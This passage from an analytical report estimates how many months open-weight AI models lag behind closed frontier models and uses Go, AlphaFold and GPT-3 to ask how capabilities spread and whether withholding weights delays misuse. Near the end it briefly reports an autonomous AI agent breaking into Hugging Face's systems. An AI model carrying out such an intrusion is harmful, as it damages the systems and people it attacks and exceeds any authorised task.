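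Two government bodies run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cyber tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did much the same for a model from another Chinese company. Mozilla, which argues for open models, published an estimate in *The state of open source AI* (2026) that uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of task a model can finish.

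| Source | Date | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | capabilities index, average | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | capabilities index, average | 4 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
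| AISI | July 2026 | best open models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | task length | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

The length of task that closed models can finish doubles about every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can finish tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can finish a 12-hour task half the time, the best open model should finish a task of about seven hours equally often.

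The estimates differ on whether the gap is growing. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, but AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025.

### Public and private tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag depends on who tested it. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

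CAISI's scale works like Elo ratings in Go, with the task as the opponent. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

The gap hardly shows on well-known public tests. On three sets of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. These tests differ in difficulty as well as secrecy. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the best models, and GPT-5.5 also led by 71% to 32% on a hard cybersecurity test that is public.

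Still, the WeirdML team's results also suggest that public tests understate open models' lag by a factor of almost two. This is probably because developers train on data that includes the test questions, or keep adjusting a model until its score on a particular test rises. Epoch AI warns that such tuning may make its own four-month average too low. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

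Private tests have the opposite bias, in favor of closed models. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to part of one private benchmark, which could have raised the scores of closed models. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's weights on rented servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It had also chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results. The eight-month lag it found is therefore better evidence than the two-month lag in DeepSeek's report, at least for the kinds of task CAISI chose.

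### What counts as catching up

Scores have margins of error, so researchers have to decide when an open model has caught up with a closed one. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule favors open models, especially when the scores are uncertain. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

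The measured lag also depends on whether one counts from the start or the end of a closed model's time at the top. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Suppose that the next clearly better closed model was Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, was exactly as good as GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release, as CAISI did in that comparison, gives a lag of about eight and a half months. Epoch counts from the last day on which no closed model was clearly better, which gives just over five months. Part of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's four may therefore come from this choice rather than the tests.

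Epoch's two averages are also not quite comparable, because it averaged the delay over levels of capability in October 2025 and over days in May 2026. The second average is well within the first's 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open models had fallen further behind.

The lag also varies a lot around the average. By Epoch's rule, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

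### One model, several lags

The lag also depends on the task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as a closed model from December 2025 in CAISI's overall ranking but matched one from February 2026 in cyber. Within cyber, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks, but in a simulated attack on a company network it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than a model seven months older that had not been among the best, so its lag was longer than AISI's headline range. AISI has only a few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

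Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. In a joint cyber test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. They did not convert this result into a lag in months.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that a forecast based on a single measure can mislead. On one general index, the gap had been shrinking since 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout. On the forecast date, the best open model was still 93 days behind on Raschka's index, which comes from the same testing firm as the first index but uses a different scale.

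### Release dates on both sides

Closed models exist before customers can use them, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier in private. Epoch's table gives one measurable case. It lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as the release date. Starting from publication would add 117 days to the lag of any open model that matched o3, about as much as Epoch's whole average for 2026. (The released version may have differed from the one OpenAI first announced.)

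The end date can also be unclear, because a lab may launch a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after its launch to work on safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Both problems affect estimates for GLM-5.3. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities had arrived five months later. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and "similar" is less exact than a score. Barry estimates a lag of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The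 Epoch Brief* that this estimate puts the model level with closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If Epoch counted back from October, the lag when the weights came out was closer to Anthropic's five months. If it counted back from the release, GLM-5.3 was only level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

People usually wait longer for a model they can run at home than for one with open weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights. Even at one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for such cards match the best AI models within a year.

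### Which Go lags these figures match

| Lag in Go | Length | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol match to ELF OpenGo's weights | 778 days | most of the estimates above |
| AlphaGo Zero paper to ELF OpenGo's weights | 195 days | none |
| AlphaGo Zero manuscript to ELF OpenGo's weights | 390 days | none |
| first AlphaGo paper to Fine Art's tournament win | 14 months | no direct one |
| AlphaGo Zero paper to a program that a small team could train | 607 days | none |

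The AI estimates start when a developer releases a closed model, so their closest counterpart in Go is the time from AlphaGo's public success to downloadable weights. Epoch's figure of four months isn't comparable to the 195 days after the AlphaGo Zero paper, because that count starts when DeepMind published a method, and none of the AI estimates includes the date a method became public.

An index is still only loosely comparable to the 778 days measured for Go, because that figure starts from the first superhuman program, while an index also counts each small improvement between one closed model and the next. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Go measurement. It divides the history of language models into three eras and counts from the first closed model of each. In each new era, open models caught up in about half the time they took in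 the previous one. But three eras allow only two such comparisons, and the result depends on where one draws the boundaries.

The AI estimates leave out the time before a model's release, so they have no counterpart to DeepMind's private lead. For Go, the date *Nature* received the AlphaGo Zero manuscript gives at least a minimum for that lead. The equivalent of Fine Art would be a rival company's closed model matching the leader's. Rivals sometimes tie, as in October 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, according to Mantell and Stewart. The estimates above do not measure how long closed rivals take to catch up, because they compare open models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones.

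Epoch's consumer-hardware estimate is about running a model, so it is comparable to the time before superhuman Go programs could run on home computers, not to the 607 days before a small team could train one. Superhuman Go reached home computers almost as soon as ELF OpenGo's weights were released, because the program needed only one graphics card.

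## Does the spread of Go strength predict the spread of frontier AI?

Superhuman Go programs appeared in several places soon after DeepMind explained how to build one. It is tempting to expect the same of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero method, other developers matched a frontier capability within months.
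2. Frontier AI resembles Go in the respects that made this possible.
3. Frontier AI capabilities will therefore spread about as fast once someone publishes how to build them.

The first premise is true of Facebook, which released ELF OpenGo 195 days after the paper. But Facebook had 2,000 GPUs, and a program that a small team could train took 607 days to appear. Facebook also showed only that ELF OpenGo was superhuman, not that it was as strong as AlphaGo Zero. The second premise is harder to judge, because superhuman Go play was easier to copy than frontier AI in some respects and harder in others.

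### Rewards and data

A computer can simulate Go perfectly and the rules determine who won, so a team that repeated DeepMind's training got the same feedback as DeepMind. Some frontier AI training works this way too. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on a piece of code, and DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely by rewarding answers that passed such checks. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who develops open models at the research institute Ai2, expects open models to stay close behind in coding because code can be checked this way and because so much of it is public.

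Nobody has an equally cheap way to check a legal brief or a business plan. Developers have to pay experts to judge such work or learn from users' reactions, and the largest companies can hire more experts and learn from more users. Lambert thinks these advantages have given them only small leads so far.

AlphaGo Zero also needed no outside data, so DeepMind could not have slowed anyone down by withholding its own. Language models need enormous amounts of text, but getting it was not the main obstacle in 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities of how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread, puts the cost of GPT-3's raw training text at about $660,000 and the typical project's computing costs at 31 times that. Data can be much more expensive in other fields. OpenFold, an academic project that copies DeepMind's protein models, spent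 about $15 million of its $17 million in computing on preparing data for its latest model, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. But OpenFold publishes its data, so the next team does not have to pay for it again.

### The cost of training and running a model

ELF's second network took 74 GPU-years, or about 650,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would have cost $1.9 million, and KataGo's June 2019 run about $37,000. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a report of up to $100 million for its successor, GPT-4. Few of the many companies that can afford $1.9 million can also afford $100 million.

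Against this, there is far more money to be made from AI than from Go. Golaxy's company lived on prize money, while developers of language models can raise large investments because they expect large revenues. Some followers also need much less than the leader. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 cost $294,000 to train on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. (Such figures usually leave out failed experiments. With those included, Rethink Priorities puts GPT-3 at $49 million.)

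A finished Go network runs on one graphics card, while the largest open models need more than one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3 (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that misuse risk from such models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, since others lack the hardware and expertise to run or modify them.

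But people can rent hardware. Rethink Priorities estimated that running BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size, for a day would cost $240 and generate 150 million words. Some open models are also smaller, and the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The size of the best open models therefore does little to stop companies from using them.

### Secrecy, moving leaders and distillation

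DeepMind's 2017 paper was detailed enough for other programmers to rebuild most of AlphaGo Zero from it. Leading AI companies now disclose much less. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think that efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. The argument from Go is about what happens after a method is published, so it does not directly apply to most closed models.

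Developers of open models still publish, and others can learn from them, as KataGo's developer learned from Leela Zero and ELF. DeepSeek submitted R1 to peer review in *Nature*. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that the company "basically showed its hand", which allows others to verify and improve the method. Weights can also leak. Meta announced its Llama model on 24 February 2023 for approved researchers only, and someone leaked the weights on 3 March (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

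Go developers also had years to catch up with AlphaGo after DeepMind retired it, whereas AI companies keep releasing better models. Lambert describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", about six months behind. The leader's continued progress does not slow the spread of any particular capability, but by the time others can do what the leader did last year, the leader can do something new.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, probably makes frontier AI spread faster than superhuman Go play did. Go developers could train on the outputs of open programs but not on AlphaGo's, whereas anyone with an account can collect a closed language model's outputs. Just Security reports Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In the same month, February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek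 in a memo to Congress of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Reuters report in The News.

Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse. It is also unclear from the number of exchanges how much the Chinese models improved as a result. In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distilled products can appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. This wording leaves open whether they are comparable at anything else. Lambert believes distillation explains much of how open models keep up. He expects it to matter less as training relies more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of another model's answers.

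### GPT-3, AlphaFold and DeepSeek-R1

Other capabilities have spread from one developer to others under different conditions, which helps to separate the causes.

| Leader's model | Follower | Time | What the follower had | What probably helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | published method | known success |
| GPT-3 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | published method, newer chips | known success and publication |
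| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7–8 months | outline from a conference | known success |
| AlphaFold 2, paper and weights, July 2021 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 11 months | paper and weights | publication and released weights |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024, and Boltz-1, November 2024 | 4 and 6 months | published method | publication |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | access to outputs, no method | known success, with distillation disputed |

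OpenAI published a detailed description of its language model GPT-3 but not the weights. DeepMind trained a better model within seven months and kept it private. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, came 23 months after GPT-3, and researchers still had to apply for its weights. Rethink Priorities attributes the delay mainly to the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. Meta's final training run cost about a seventh of OpenAI's, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

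According to the same study, publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped followers most. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but they had not realised how useful such a large language model would be. One researcher estimates that publishing the exact training settings saved a follower only about 8% of the computation, with a range of 1% to 20%. GPT-3 is also a counterexample to the argument from Go, at least for open models, because nobody released an equally good model for two years even though the method was public.

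DeepMind's AlphaFold programs predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 won a prediction contest in late 2020 by a wide margin. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how another team then built RoseTTAFold "in the absence of a published method". The team knew AlphaFold 2's main design features from a conference talk and experimented with ways to combine them. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but clearly better than the other programs in the contest. The team was unusually well prepared, since its own earlier method had come second.

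DeepMind later published AlphaFold 2's weights and a description of the program, but not the training code. The OpenFold project wrote its own code and trained a new network on 44 GPUs. According to *OpenProteinSet*, the paper on OpenFold's training data, the new network averaged 73.8 on 90 test proteins or parts of proteins and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The replication was not fully independent. Training a separate network for one early step would have cost too much, so the team used AlphaFold 2's weights to generate some of the training data.

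AlphaFold 3 is the closest parallel to AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind again published a method and withheld the weights. Understanding AI reports that ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery released models within months by following the training details in the paper. MIT News reports that MIT researchers started from the same approach and released Boltz-1 in November 2024. The delays of four and six months are close to the six and a half months between the AlphaGo Zero paper and ELF. However, these models were only partial replications, and OpenFold took until October 2025 to release a preview of its own version.

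DeepMind's restrictions also gave others a reason to try to replicate its work. AlphaFold 3 was not available for commercial use, and according to MIT News, this started a global race to build a version that was. Drug companies helped pay for OpenFold because they did not want to depend on Google.

**DeepSeek-R1.** OpenAI said that o1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning but did not publish the method. DeepSeek still matched o1 in less time than Facebook took to follow AlphaGo Zero, even though Facebook had a paper to work from. Mahmood, a policy analyst, told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had used a "distillation attack" to create R1. DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

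OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. DeepSeek's published method also plausibly explains how R1 learned to reason without a teacher model. R1's base model could still have learned from OpenAI's outputs, and outsiders can't check this without the training data. Most likely, DeepSeek already had much of the necessary expertise, and o1 showed it which direction would work.

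In all three fields, knowing that something worked was enough for a few well-prepared rivals to reproduce it. Fine Art's early start fits this pattern, although Tencent also had DeepMind's first paper. A detailed method mattered more to teams with less experience or money. However, these cases are all successes, and failed attempts are much less likely to become known.

### Why followers can catch up and still be behind

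Pilz and colleagues explain how a capability can spread while the leader stays ahead. A developer invests i dollars, which buy a certain amount of computation, which in turn produces a certain performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h depends on the price of hardware and f_a on the efficiency of the algorithms, and both improve over time. As they improve, the same performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same budget also buys better performance, which is called the performance effect. The developer with the most money benefits as well, and usually reaches the next capability first.

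Followers can close the gap if improvement beyond some level has no further use. This is true for Go players who want reliable advice, since any program far above human level will do. But a company that wants to win tournaments still benefits from improvement, because a slightly stronger program can take every title. Fine Art was still winning in August 2019, even though several superhuman programs were free.

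*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a leader whose spending on computation grows exponentially and a follower whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the leader's effective computation grows faster. The paper calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between leader and follower eventually shrinks to zero. Every measure with an upper limit is meek. Assuming reasonably regular growth, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is the amount of computation.

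Suppose a Go program gains 400 Elo points each time its computation grows tenfold, and two programs start level with the human champion. If the leader's computation grows tenfold every year and the follower's grows by a factor of 3.16, the leader gains 400 points a year and the follower gains 200.

| After | Leader beats champion | Follower beats champion | Leader beats follower |
|---|---|---|---|
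| 1 year | 90.9% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 years | 99.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 4 years | 99.99% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

After four years, the two programs beat the champion almost equally often, but the follower hardly ever beats the leader. Both results come from the same ratings. A win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, so the two programs' win rates against the champion end up close together, while their Elo ratings have no limit in this example and the gap between them keeps growing.

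The same distinction applies to AI. If harm requires only that a model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, the capability should eventually spread to cheap models, much as superhuman Go did. If it requires outwitting defenders who have the newest model, the leader's advantage can last. But the theory describes the long run. Even where cheap models eventually catch up, the gap may widen for years before it closes, and secret improvements to algorithms could delay their catching up further.

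### Whom withholding a model delays

A developer that withholds weights delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. Commey's model of this has two main groups, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ. The chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−λt)

and this is the share of the capability that releasing the weights would add for that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so releasing the weights would add more for defenders. With rates of 0.2 and 1.5, it would add 82% for adversaries and only 22% for defenders. Casual attackers, who have almost no other source, would gain nearly the full capability in either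 case.

Go had a similar asymmetry, since Tencent built Fine Art without access to AlphaGo while players outside China had to use weaker free programs.

Commey also considers giving selected defenders the model first and releasing it to everyone later. The defenders benefit only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute. If they do so at a rate μ and have exclusive access for τ years, their chance of success is

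μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With a one-year head start, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, the chance is 70%. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), it is 11%, and extending the head start barely helps.

Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with built-in safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. With narrower and wider ranges of assumptions, the share for controlled access varied from 7.7% to 32.3%. Nobody has measured the rates for real adversaries or defenders.

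### Arguments over delaying publication

The case for delay is that it gives people time to prepare, and that developers cannot take back a model once they release it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can remove the safeguards from open weights. They propose making models more open only as developers show that the risks are manageable.

Developers have delayed publication before. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model's weights 264 days after announcing the model. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. It believes both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models. It also estimates that without the GPT-3 paper and related publications, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months (range: 1 to 18 months). If so, withholding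 them for several years would have gained little more time than withholding them for one year.

A common objection is that delay slows science. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter criticising *Nature* for publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without enough detail to test or use the program. The journal's editor, Magdalena Skipper, replied that it sometimes accepts papers without public code for reasons such as biosecurity, and can ask for pseudocode instead (Retraction Watch, *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). Besides safety, DeepMind considered commercial interests. Its head of AI science, Pushmeet Kohli, said the company had to balance access for scientists against the drug research of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs.

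Commercial interests can distort the decision in either direction. Commey points out that a company profits from restricting access even if doing so makes no one safer, but may also release too much if other people are the ones harmed by misuse.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Safeguards on commercial models classed the attacker's commands as dangerous and blocked their analysis, so the security team used the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This was a single incident, and Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having an open model as a backup.

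The half year that the AlphaGo Zero paper spent at *Nature* was an accidental test of delayed publication. Facebook's team started only after the paper appeared, so earlier publication would probably have meant an earlier ELF OpenGo. But the delay did not keep Fine Art, which followed the 2016 AlphaGo paper, from winning tournaments. Delay therefore seems to slow developers who are waiting for a published method more than rivals who are already building. The Go case can't show whether the extra time is worth having, because nobody needed to prepare defences against a Go program.

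### What Go predicts and what would refute it

Go supports a prediction about frontier AI under three conditions:

- Other developers know the method in enough detail to rebuild the system.
- A computer can cheaply check whether the system succeeds.
- Several organisations can afford the training and want to do it.

If all three hold, at least one other developer should match the published capability within about a year, and small teams should follow a year or two later, once training is cheaper. For an open version to exist, one of the developers that succeeds must also release its weights, as Facebook did. GPT-3 met the third condition less well than Go did because few organisations could afford to train such a model, so the open version took longer.

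The prediction is about matching a fixed capability, not catching up with a leader that keeps improving. It is also weaker for work that only people can judge, because the evidence from Go includes no such work.

The forecast would be wrong if several well-funded teams tried to copy a capability that met all three conditions and none had succeeded after two years. If capabilities with secret methods regularly spread as fast as those with published ones, the forecast could still hold, but publication would not be what makes capabilities spread. DeepSeek-R1 is already one such case. To find out whether it is typical, researchers would have to list capabilities when they first appear, note what the developer disclosed, and record both failed and successful attempts to copy them.
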